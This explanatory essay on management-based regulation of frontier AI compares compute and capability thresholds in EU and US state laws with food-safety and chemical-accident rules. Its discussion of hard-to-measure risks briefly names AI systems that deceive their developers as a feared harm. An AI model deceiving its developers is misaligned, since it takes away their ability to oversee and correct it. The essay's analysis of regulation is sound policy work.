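# Management-based regulation of frontier AI without fixed capability categories

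## What management-based regulation is and when it is used

Management-based regulation requires a firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them, follow the plan and keep records, but lets the firm choose the controls. Governments use it for meat plants, seafood processors and sites that hold dangerous chemicals, and lawmakers have begun to apply it to artificial intelligence.

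Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, which can perform a wide range of tasks. As of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) only 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026.

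### Three places to put a rule

The basic theory comes from Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*. They divide a firm's activity into three stages. The firm plans, it acts, and its actions have outputs, which include harm to other people as well as the goods it sells. Each stage has its own kind of rule:

- A management-based rule applies at the planning stage. It lists what a firm's plan must cover, such as hazards, monitoring and staff training, and leaves the substance to the firm.
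- A prescriptive rule applies at the acting stage. It names the technology or the step that the firm must use. Coglianese and Lazer call this technology-based regulation.
- A performance standard applies at the output stage. It sets a measurable result and leaves the means to the firm.

American regulators have used all three on roast beef. The main danger is that *Salmonella* bacteria survive the cooking. Before 1999 the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which inspects meat for the US Department of Agriculture, had a prescriptive rule that required plants to meet set times and temperatures, and FSIS inspectors checked that they did. A later guidance sheet, RiverStone Health's *Time and Temperature Table for Cooked Beef or Pork (not Poultry)*, illustrates this kind of rule by telling cooks to hold every part of the meat at 130°F for at least 112 minutes.

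FSIS's *Performance Standards for the Production of Certain Meat and Poultry Products* (1999) replaced the cooking recipe with a required result. The current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for the production of cooked beef, roast beef*, requires a "6.5-log10 reduction" of *Salmonella* or an equivalent. An *x*-log10 reduction divides the expected number of bacteria by 10^*x*, so any one bacterium survives with probability 1/10^*x*, or about one in 3.2 million when *x* is 6.5. FSIS had first proposed a 7-log10 reduction, or one in ten million, which would require nine more minutes of cooking at 130°F. A plant may choose how to achieve the reduction, but its process must include a cooking step.

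The management-based version is Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), the planning system that US regulators require of many food processors. Under HACCP, the plant has to identify the steps where its roast beef could become dangerous, such as cooking and cooling. Cooling is a risk because the spores of some bacteria survive the oven and can grow in warm meat. The plant then sets its own limits for those steps, monitors them and records the results. HACCP by itself does not specify how many bacteria must be killed.

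FSIS combined the three approaches. It expected plants to write HACCP plans whose limits would achieve the performance standard, and it kept the old times and temperatures as "safe harbors" for plants that preferred to follow prescribed steps. Several commenters argued that letting each plant set its own safety objectives would be more consistent with HACCP, but FSIS refused. In its view, plants needed both HACCP as a framework for their controls and a performance standard that set how effective those controls had to be. FSIS could take that position because it had a numerical standard for the plans to meet.

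Regulators sometimes confusingly call management-based rules "performance-based", since both kinds leave the firm a good deal of freedom. A committee of the US National Academies, in *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018), sorted rules by whether they command a means or an end, and by whether they aim at one cause of a problem or at the problem as a whole. In this classification, a management-based rule commands a means, because the firm must analyse its risks and run a safety programme and may not substitute something else. A firm that misses a performance standard has broken the law however carefully it planned. Under a management-based rule, a firm that carries out every required step has complied with that rule even if the result is bad, while a firm without a plan has broken it even if its safety record is spotless.

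### The two conditions

The choice among the three instruments matters because researching, writing and enforcing rules costs money, and because regulators usually know less than the firm does about how its operations cause harm. Coglianese and Lazer therefore base the choice on what a regulator can find out cheaply, which they reduce to two conditions.

One factor in choosing a type of regulation is the cost of measuring the harmful output. The measurement can be indirect, as long as the proxy tracks the harm closely. For instance, a regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from what goes into the process, without using a detector. Where measurement is cheap, a performance standard is workable, and it generally costs less than a prescriptive rule because each firm can look for its own cheapest way to comply.

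The other condition is how alike the regulated firms are. A sector counts as homogeneous only if most firms have similar operations at a given moment and their technology stays fairly stable over time. The regulator can then work out a good method once and require every firm to use it.

| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms unlike, or technology changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm cheap to measure** | Performance standard or prescriptive rule | Performance standard |
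| **Harm costly to measure** | Prescriptive rule | Management-based rule |

In the bottom right-hand cell, the regulator can neither check the result nor prescribe the steps the firm should take. The firm still knows its own process, so the regulator requires it to use that knowledge. This is partly a choice by elimination, since Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based regulation "if nowhere else" where the other two instruments are not feasible. They describe its benefits as potential, because they depend on whether the regulator can get firms to plan seriously and then carry out their plans. They also concede that the conditions that stop a regulator from writing a prescriptive rule tend to make it hard for the same regulator to tell good management from bad.

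Food processing belongs in that cell. Meat inspectors traditionally relied on sight and smell, which cannot detect microbes. Laboratory tests can, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. Plants also differ greatly, even within a narrow industry. When the US Food and Drug Administration extended HACCP to fruit juice, it observed that no two processors used the same ingredients, technique or premises.

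Chemical accidents fit at least as well. No laboratory test exists for safe chemical handling, and a serious accident is rare at any one site, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Two American programmes address these accidents. Process safety management (PSM) is the planning standard that the US workplace safety regulator adopted in 1992 to protect workers at sites holding listed hazardous chemicals. The Risk Management Program (RMP) is the US environmental regulator's parallel rule, meant to protect the public around such sites. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, PSM covered more than 25,000 facilities and RMP more than 15,000, from pharmaceutical makers to public wastewater works.

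### Where frontier AI falls

Frontier AI developers are a very different population. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten firms in the United States, building systems that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The firms do broadly the same thing: they train very large neural networks on huge amounts of data, then refine, test and deploy them. Because there are so few firms, regulators can understand their work fairly well without a big increase in state capacity, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). However, Gul describes dozens of Chinese developers, and a rule that included firms a few months behind the leaders would cover a larger and less stable group, though still far fewer than 25,000 facilities. If similarity at a single moment were all that mattered,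 a regulator could study the best developer's safety practices and require them of the rest.

The trouble with doing so is that the technology changes fast. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason about a question before answering, which did better on many tasks the longer it ran. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that practically every other frontier developer then copied the approach. A prescriptive rule from early 2024, built around the training methods of the day, would have needed rewriting within months. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) concludes more generally that heavy early regulation works badly when it rests on technical assumptions that can later change. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" and attributes it to the pace of change. Under Coglianese and Lazer's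 definition, that is enough to move frontier AI into the right-hand column, however similar the firms are.

Management-based regulation also suits frontier AI because the risks are hard to measure. The harms that worry people most include large cyberattacks, biological weapons, and systems that deceive their developers. A regulator cannot wait to count such catastrophes, just as a chemical inspector cannot wait for explosions. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that there is "considerable uncertainty and disagreement" about how to identify and measure the risks, and about when they will arise.

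A regulator might instead base a performance standard on a proxy for harm. High-hazard industries track near misses, but the National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, from the same 2018 study, warns that such data may correlate too weakly with major accidents to support an enforceable standard, even where it helps a regulator monitor safety. For AI, tests of what a model can do could serve as a proxy, though people will disagree about how well they predict harm. On Coglianese and Lazer's logic, anyone who thinks the tests predict harm well should prefer a performance standard to a planning duty, and the case for planning grows stronger the less someone trusts the tests.

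Frontier AI does belong in the management-based cell, but for different reasons from food. One consequence is that the case for regulating AI this way could be temporary. Juice makers will always have different premises and different fruit, but if AI methods settled down and the tests improved, developers would differ too little to prevent regulators from using ordinary prescriptive rules and performance standards.

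The second concerns what the firm knows. Coglianese and Lazer assume that a firm can work out how to prevent harm more easily than the government can. This seems right for AI developers, who see their own systems daily and notice changes first. But a meat plant can also look up how many minutes at 130°F will kill the bacteria. A developer has no such table for deception, so it may know more than any official and still not know enough to prevent harm. A planning duty cannot supply a control that nobody has invented yet, but it can make the developer look for hazards and write down what it finds. That has some value of its own, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think that reducing uncertainty about the risks is arguably the chief task of frontier regulation for now.

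### Leashes and guardrails

The best-known argument for management-based regulation of AI starts instead from the variety of AI. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) discuss AI of every kind. Their examples include a self-driving car that struck and killed a woman in Arizona, social media feeds that a London coroner linked to a girl's suicide, and experimental hiring software at Amazon that favoured men. They also cite a repository of more than 1,000 AI risks kept by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They argue that no single design standard or test could cover such varied uses and risks, and that the tools also keep changing.

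Their metaphor of leashes and guardrails follows from that. A guardrail is a fixed barrier along a known road, but AI has too many uses, some of them new, for a regulator to build a barrier for each. A leash lets a dog explore but protects other people only while someone holds it. Under management-based regulation, the law requires the firm's managers and engineers to keep holding the leash.

Much of this variety disappears when only a handful of frontier developers are regulated, since the rules need not also cover car brakes and film recommendations. The developers' models still have many uses, however. Coglianese and Crum point out that an AI-assisted braking system can be given the same test as any other brake, whereas a general-purpose model has so many uses that a uniform performance test is much harder to devise. For frontier AI, then, variety of use matters mainly because it makes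 harm hard to measure, and it does little to show that the firms differ from one another.

Where a risk is specific and the right response is plain, they would also allow a prescriptive rule alongside the planning duty. For example, a law might require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks for instructions for self-harm. Such mixtures are normal in high-hazard industries, as the National Academies found, and the roast beef rule is one example.

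The metaphor leaves out that the firm holding the leash also profits from loosening it. A good fit with the two conditions shows that the alternatives are worse, not that planning duties work. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, found that such strategies can improve what firms do, but judged the gains too small and unreliable to make these strategies the mainstay of environmental protection. The National Academies complained that there was no systematic research on which type of regulation works, and where.

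For frontier AI, lawmakers have often tied planning duties to a fixed capability category, a legal class of models defined in advance by what the models can do or by a proxy such as the computing power used in training. Rapid technological change undermines these definitions for the same reason it undermines prescriptive rules. Governing frontier developers through planning duties without such categories would require another legal way to decide who must plan. The regulator would also have to judge whether a plan controls the risk, even though it has no equivalent of the *Salmonella* number.

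## How fixed compute and capability categories go wrong

The European Union and three American states decide which AI developers must plan for severe risks mainly by how much computation they use to train a model. These laws set a compute threshold, which is a total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Developers also sort their own models into categories, based on what the models can do. Both compute thresholds and capability categories can become outdated, include harmless models, miss dangerous ones, and leave people disagreeing about where a model falls.

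### The numbers in current law

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes high impact capabilities when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (additions, multiplications and the like). In its questions and answers on the Act, the Commission put the cost of training such a model in the tens of millions.

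According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model qualifies as a systemic risk on capability if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The EU therefore formally has a capability category, and it uses the compute figure to presume that a model belongs in it. A provider may argue that its model is weaker than the figure implies, but it bears the burden of proof, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of the official guidelines. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model counts as a systemic risk from the moment it met the legal conditions, so the provider is not exempt for the time it spent arguing.

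California's SB 53 sets the threshold ten times higher. The law's text, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The threshold is part of the definition, so there is no presumption to rebut. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Only a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must write and follow a safety plan.

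New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The amending bill, published in January (New York State Senate, 2026), copied California's two figures. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the change narrowed the group of developers with the fullest duties. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the bill on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

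Illinois followed with its own law on 6 July 2026. The Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same compute threshold of 10^26 and revenue threshold of $500 million. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the same revenue figure for the signed law, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, although many of its duties start a year later.

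| Law | Training compute | Revenue test for the fullest duties | Route to a new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | None | The Commission amends it |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million | An agency advises yearly from 2027; the legislature amends |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million | An agency advises yearly from 2028; the legislature amends |
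| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million | An agency advises yearly from 2029; the legislature amends |

### The lines that developers draw

A capability threshold attaches consequences to something a model might be able to do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had two levels, "High" for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for models that could open up new ones. Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with non-novel chemical or biological weapons, a higher one for novel weapons, and another for AI that speeds up AI research.

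These are company policies, so they aren't fixed capability categories in the legal sense. They have some legal force, because SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its thresholds in a published plan and comply with it. They are also the best available guide to how a legal capability category would work in practice, since developers have had to apply them to real models.

### How fast a compute line goes stale

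Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose an ability takes C0 operations to train today, and the requirement falls *g*-fold a year. After *t* years it is:

C(t) = C0 / g^t

With *g* = 3, an ability that took 10^26 operations takes 10^26/27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, three years later. A model with that ability could then fall far below California's threshold. It would also be below the EU's, which it would reach after a tenfold reduction, in log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years.

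Three is a reasonable round number for *g*. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which makes *g* about 2.8. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is wide, from 5 to 14 months, so *g* could be anywhere from 1.8 to 5.3, and a tenfold reduction in compute could take between 1.4 and 3.9 years. The study measured how well models predicted ordinary text, and its data end before developers began training models to reason at length, so the rate for a dangerous ability today could be quite different.

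Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimated that the price of using a model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This figure is easy to confuse with *g*, but it can also reflect cheaper chips or lower seller margins. Using 13 in the formula would give about 4.6 × 10^22 operations after three years, about 80 times too low if *g* is really 3.

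The EU's figure is older than California's. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, traced it to the technology of late 2023. At *g* = 3, an ability that took 10^25 operations in late 2023 would take around 3.7 × 10^23 by late 2026.

A single compute threshold can't track both a dangerous ability and the most advanced models, and these laws are aimed at both. Tracking the ability means lowering the threshold every year, but tracking the most advanced models means raising it as developers spend more on training. Suppose the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, while the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. Starting from 10^26 operations, a threshold that follows the largest runs reaches 6.4 × 10^27 after three years, while one that follows the original ability falls to 3.7 × 10^24.

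California's legislature seems to have seen the problem without resolving it. In the AGORA text, the legislature instructs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates that keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier". But it also found that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

### Harmless models above the line

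Compute measures the effort that goes into training a model rather than what the model can do. A training run of 10^26 operations counts the same whether the model is designed well or badly, and whether or not the developer removed everything about dangerous biology from the training data.

The Commission has already had to deal with this problem at a lower threshold. Its guidelines treat 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that a model built only to transcribe speech or fill in missing parts of an image doesn't count, even above that figure. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reports that the guidelines call training compute an "imperfect proxy", though the most suitable one at present. An exception for narrow models is easy to apply because a transcription tool clearly does only one thing.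 A provider contesting the 10^25 presumption has a much harder task, at least part of which is trying to show that a general-purpose model is harmless.

Growth in spending makes the problem worse. When the Commission wrote its questions and answers, a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk. Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months. Many of those models will be well behind the leaders, and their number will grow the longer the threshold stays unchanged.

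How much this matters depends on what crossing the line triggers. If models above it were banned or needed a licence, misclassifying a harmless model could keep a useful product off the market. Under a planning duty, the developer of a harmless model has to study its hazards and record that it found few. That burden is bearable, though heavier for small firms, and the American revenue test spares them most of it. The regulator's staff also have more plans to read. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) described the Commission as under-resourced even before the rules applied.

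### Dangerous models below it

Missing a dangerous model is worse, because its developer may then have no duty to look for the danger. According to LexisNexis, distillation, reinforcement learning and greater efficiency undermine the EU's threshold.

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, so that the small model picks up some of the large one's ability. As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data, and running it takes about two per parameter per token.

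- The large model has a trillion parameters and trains on 17 trillion tokens. That takes about 10^26 operations.
- The large model then writes a trillion tokens of teaching material, which takes 2 × 10^24.
- The small model has 30 billion parameters and trains on ten trillion tokens, including the teaching material. That takes 1.8 × 10^24.

Even including the compute used to generate the teaching material, as a recital of the AI Act suggests, the small model's total is 3.8 × 10^24, well under both thresholds. The small model won't match the large one at everything. But if a law is concerned with one dangerous ability, regulators need to know whether the small model acquired it, and they can't tell that from the compute total.

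The California and EU thresholds also leave out the computing used to run a model after training, even though reasoning models such as o1 can do better the longer they run. California does count the reinforcement learning used to train such models. But a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations stays below California's threshold whether it works on a problem for a second or a week.

Compute thresholds can also miss modified models. Under the EU guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the firm can't know or estimate the original figure for a systemic-risk model, it uses a third of 10^25 floating-point operations instead. A firm that used a hundredth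 of the original compute to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model would be far below the one-third threshold.

SB 53 has a similar result for a different reason. The altered model may still be a frontier model, because the computing used in the original training counts towards its total. But a "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing, and the firm that altered the model hasn't. This matters more now that the best open-weight models are, by Raschka's estimate, only about three months behind the leading models.

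The American revenue test also leaves a gap, because a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could train the most capable model in the world and still not be a "large" developer. It would have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety plan. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose deciding coverage by looking at the firm as a whole, which is one way to address such cases.

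In the EU, the Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. But someone has to notice the danger first, and the developer, who is best placed to notice it, may have had no duty to check. SB 53 contains no similar power to designate models below its threshold.

### Arguments about which side a model is on

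A compute total is mostly a plain fact for the developer, but outsiders can't see it, and it depends on accounting choices such as whether to include the computing that generated training data. Disputes about capability are harder. Article 51 refers to "indicators and benchmarks" for judging high impact capabilities but doesn't specify any. Companies that have written more detailed thresholds still have trouble telling when a model has crossed them, as Anthropic found twice in 2026.

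One example is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI that accelerates AI progress, which applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 (the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public) that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, had estimated that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks.

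Including expectations is reasonable, because a threshold that required proof might apply too late to be useful. In this instance, the wording led Anthropic to declare a crossing that it could otherwise have put off. But that wording also makes the date of crossing depend on a forecast. Two companies with identical models and records could give different answers because one expected faster progress next year, and a regulator would struggle to show that either was wrong. If legal duties began at that threshold, the company that predicted slower progress would have more time before they applied.

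The other case was about chemical and biological weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold, for non-novel weapons. In November it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a step change in advance.

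That doubt is more damaging than a disagreement over the result would have been. Nobody can responsibly test for the higher threshold by having a model help build a new weapon, so evaluators have to use safer tasks and infer whether the model crosses it. The boundary is also blurred, since experts could reasonably classify a known pathogen with one altered property as either known or new. Treating a model as over the line when in doubt is a sensible policy for a company, but it doesn't settle where the line is.

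Capability thresholds avoid the problems with counting compute described in the previous sections. If a small distilled model can help someone make a weapon, it crosses the threshold however little compute it took. But someone has to test for that capability. The tests are expensive and open to dispute, and a developer that isn't covered by the law may never run them.

### Why lawmakers use bright lines anyway

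Despite these problems, four legislatures chose a compute figure, mainly because a developer can work out before training whether it will cross the threshold. For example, a company with 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, can perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second. A training run at that rate crosses 10^26 operations on its 145th day, and the company knows this when it books the chips. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to recitals in the AI Act that make the same point, that providers should know in advance that they will exceed the threshold because training takes considerable planning.

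Developers can't apply a capability test before training, because they learn what a model can do only during training or afterwards, and sometimes well after release. A duty to plan is most useful before the model exists, which is a strong argument for using compute. SB 53 also directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on simplicity and timing, but less well on outside verification.

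A compute threshold is also hard to dispute. A company with a large legal budget could argue for a long time about whether its model is dangerous, but it has much less room to argue about whether a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations exceeds a threshold of 10^26. It could stop a run just short of the threshold, but a company trying to build the best model in the world would lose a lot of performance by doing so.

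*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. It recommends starting mainly with broad principles under close supervision while the risks are poorly understood, and moving towards specific rules as regulators learn. The paper is about the safety measures that developers must take. The balance seems different for a coverage trigger, which determines who must comply. Box-ticking is a serious fault in a safety programme because people stop thinking about the hazard, but it does little harm in a trigger that only records whether a training run was large. Going out of date is a problem for both safety rules and coverage triggers.

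*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written for California's governor, similarly calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It advises lawmakers to provide ways of changing both the metric and the number. This is sensible because no number can track both how dangerous models are and how advanced the leading ones are.

The case for using a compute threshold in management-based regulation is fairly good but limited. Regulators can use one to identify, early and with little effort, the largest developers that must plan. But the threshold can't establish that everyone below it is safe, and it is a poor guide to which controls a model needs. Capability thresholds are better suited to choosing controls, provided that someone is already required to run the tests.

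### How far anyone has moved the lines

The case for bright-line thresholds depends heavily on regulators updating them, and so far they have done little updating. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the EU's thresholds "when necessary" to reflect advances in the state of the art, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this by delegated act, a kind of secondary law, without reopening the whole statute.

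LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, though that work might have made the capability route more usable. In April, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

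The Commission can quickly change a threshold that isn't set by statute. Between the preliminary and final versions of its guidelines, it raised the lower compute threshold, for classifying a model as general-purpose, from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP.

The American agencies have weaker powers. They can only recommend a new definition, which the state legislature would have to pass, and they haven't yet had to use that power. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, about fifteen months after the governor signed SB 53. At *g* = 3, an ability that took 10^26 operations at signing would take about 2.5 × 10^25 by then. In Illinois the first report is due by 1 January 2029, when an ability that took 10^26 operations at that law's signing would take about 6.4 × 10^24.

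Legislatures can act quickly. New York rewrote its coverage test to match California's within about three months after the governor first signed the law, before it had taken effect. The rewrite did not change the 10^26 figure.

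## Deciding which firms must plan

A regulator that requires firms to plan can let them choose their own controls, but it must still specify which firms the requirement covers. It does this with a coverage trigger, such as a compute threshold. Regulators of chemicals and food have used other kinds of trigger for decades, and the problems with those triggers can help show how one for AI might work without sorting models into classes.

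### Lists of chemicals

The two American programmes for preventing chemical accidents, PSM and RMP, both start from a list of substances. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) keeps the PSM list, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps the RMP list. Each list gives a threshold quantity for every substance, and a site with more than that amount in one process must comply. PSM also covers processes with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable liquid or gas.

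A plant manager can apply this test with a stock sheet. It works well for a poisonous gas, which is dangerous wherever it leaks, but much less well for reactive hazards. These often depend on the temperature, impurities, or what else is in the tank, since two substances that are harmless separately can explode when mixed.

OSHA chose which reactive chemicals to list by using ratings from the National Fire Protection Association, a standards body that rates the instability of substances on a scale from 0 to 4. It listed the substances rated 3 or 4 in the 1975 edition, and they made up 38 of the 137 entries on the PSM list. But the association had designed the ratings for emergency crews, and they describe a substance by itself or with water, not mixed with other chemicals. The edition covered only 325 substances, while national and international regulations list more than 200,000. EPA decided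 that it didn't know enough to write criteria for reactivity, so it didn't include any chemicals for that reason in its 1994 list of 130.

These details come from *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), a report by the Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. To find out how much the lists missed, the Board searched more than 40 data sources and found 167 serious reactive incidents in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people. The Board said these totals were almost certainly too low because the data were so poor.

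More than half of the 167 incidents involved chemicals that neither programme covered. The figures for each programme were:

| | Chemical covered | Chemical not covered | Board could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PSM** | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| **RMP** | 20% | 60% | 20% |

The borrowed ratings did even worse. Only 10% of the incidents involved a chemical rated 3 or 4, and about 60% involved one that was unrated or rated zero.

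The study has limits. The Board could check whether a chemical was listed but not whether the site held enough of it to be covered, and some incidents happened before the rules existed. The study also looked only at reactive incidents, so the percentages don't show what share of all chemical accidents the lists miss. Even so, they show that a list of dangerous things works badly when the danger depends on how things are combined and under what conditions.

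A wider duty to plan might have helped, because published literature already described the hazard in over 90% of the incidents. The Board had information about causes for only a fifth of the incidents, but in more than 60% of those, firms had identified or evaluated hazards poorly.

### Ammonium nitrate in West, Texas

On 17 April 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser company in the town of West, Texas. The chemical was not on the lists that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency used to decide which firms had to plan for chemical accidents. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016).

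RMP did cover West Fertilizer, however, because the site stored ammonia, which is on EPA's list. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *West Preliminary Findings*, the company's analysis of how an accident could affect its neighbours considered only an ammonia leak. The list had therefore determined both whether the company had to plan and which hazard it analysed. A law can avoid the second effect by using a crude test only to decide who must plan, and requiring the plan to cover every serious hazard on the site.

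The regulators had been warned more than once. After a fire and explosion at the chemical company Napp Technologies in 1995, six trade unions petitioned OSHA to extend PSM to more reactive chemicals. Two industry associations replied that doing so would raise costs without much benefit. In 1997 a joint OSHA and EPA investigation recommended that both agencies review their lists. OSHA considered adding ammonium nitrate in the late 1990s, then shelved the idea in 2001.

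The 2013 West Fertilizer explosion did little to speed up regulation of ammonium nitrate. The Chemical Safety Board asked EPA to add fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate to its Risk Management Program (RMP), and asked OSHA either to cover it under the Process Safety Management standard or to revise its explosives standard, according to ISHN's *Chemical Safety Board wraps up investigation into 2013 West Fertilizer blast*. EPA left it out of the January 2017 RMP amendments and planned no immediate action, according to the Board's *Status Change Summary* on the request. By 2023, EPA had said only that it intended to evaluate a listing in a future action, according to the Board's *Status Change Summary* (2023).

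Neither EPA nor OSHA has listed ammonium nitrate in the thirteen years since the explosion. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in February, would relax parts of RMP, and its summary of changes mentions no new substances. OSHA revived its plans to revise PSM, and Reed Smith's *OSHA PSM Rule Revisions Revived* reported that the options included a longer chemical list. But J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* shows that OSHA has since moved the revision to its "long-term actions".

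This is discouraging for anyone who hopes regulators will keep AI thresholds up to date. OSHA and EPA left the gap open even though they had expert staff, regulated a much slower-moving technology, and knew of a specific substance that had killed people.

### Duties that need no list

American law can also regulate hazards that no list mentions. OSHA's general duty clause, which dates from 1970, requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act* explains that the clause applies to all employers, regardless of industry.

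Congress put a similar clause for chemical releases into the Clean Air Act in 1990. It requires the owner of a site to identify hazards, design and maintain a safe facility, and limit the damage from any release. The clause covers the chemicals on the RMP list and "any other extremely hazardous substance", in any amount. EPA's *General Duty Clause Fact Sheet* (2020) warns that a site can't avoid the duty by cutting its stocks below the RMP threshold. EPA's *Chemical Accident Prevention Enforcement* says the agency also reads "extremely hazardous" broadly. *Enforcement Trends Under The Clean Air Act's General Duty Clause* (Ware, 2020) suggests that EPA now expects a full risk plan from some plants whose chemicals are unlisted.

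So management-based regulation without fixed categories already exists, at least on paper. The difficulty is enforcing it. Since a general duty doesn't tell a firm exactly what to do, the regulator has to prove afterwards that the firm should have done something else. Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause* sets out the four things that OSHA must prove, under a test that comes from court precedents and from the commission that hears appeals against OSHA's citations:

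- Employees were exposed to a hazard that the employer had failed to remove.
- The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
- The hazard was killing or seriously injuring people, or was likely to.
- A feasible and useful way to correct it was available.

A case can fail on any of these. When a roofer died of complications from heat stroke in 2012, OSHA cited the employer under the clause. The commission threw out the citation because the heat index that day hadn't reached the "caution" level on the National Weather Service's chart and OSHA hadn't shown that the work was strenuous. Under OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, inspectors may cite a hazard only if they can document that employees were exposed to it in the previous six months.

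Partly because of these hurdles, OSHA uses the clause sparingly. It issued 3,816 general duty citations in the 1979 fiscal year, 533 in 1982, about 1,600 in 2010 and about 900 in 2018. The 2018 citations made up around 1.5% of all the violations OSHA found that year, compared with 11.6% for its fall protection rule.

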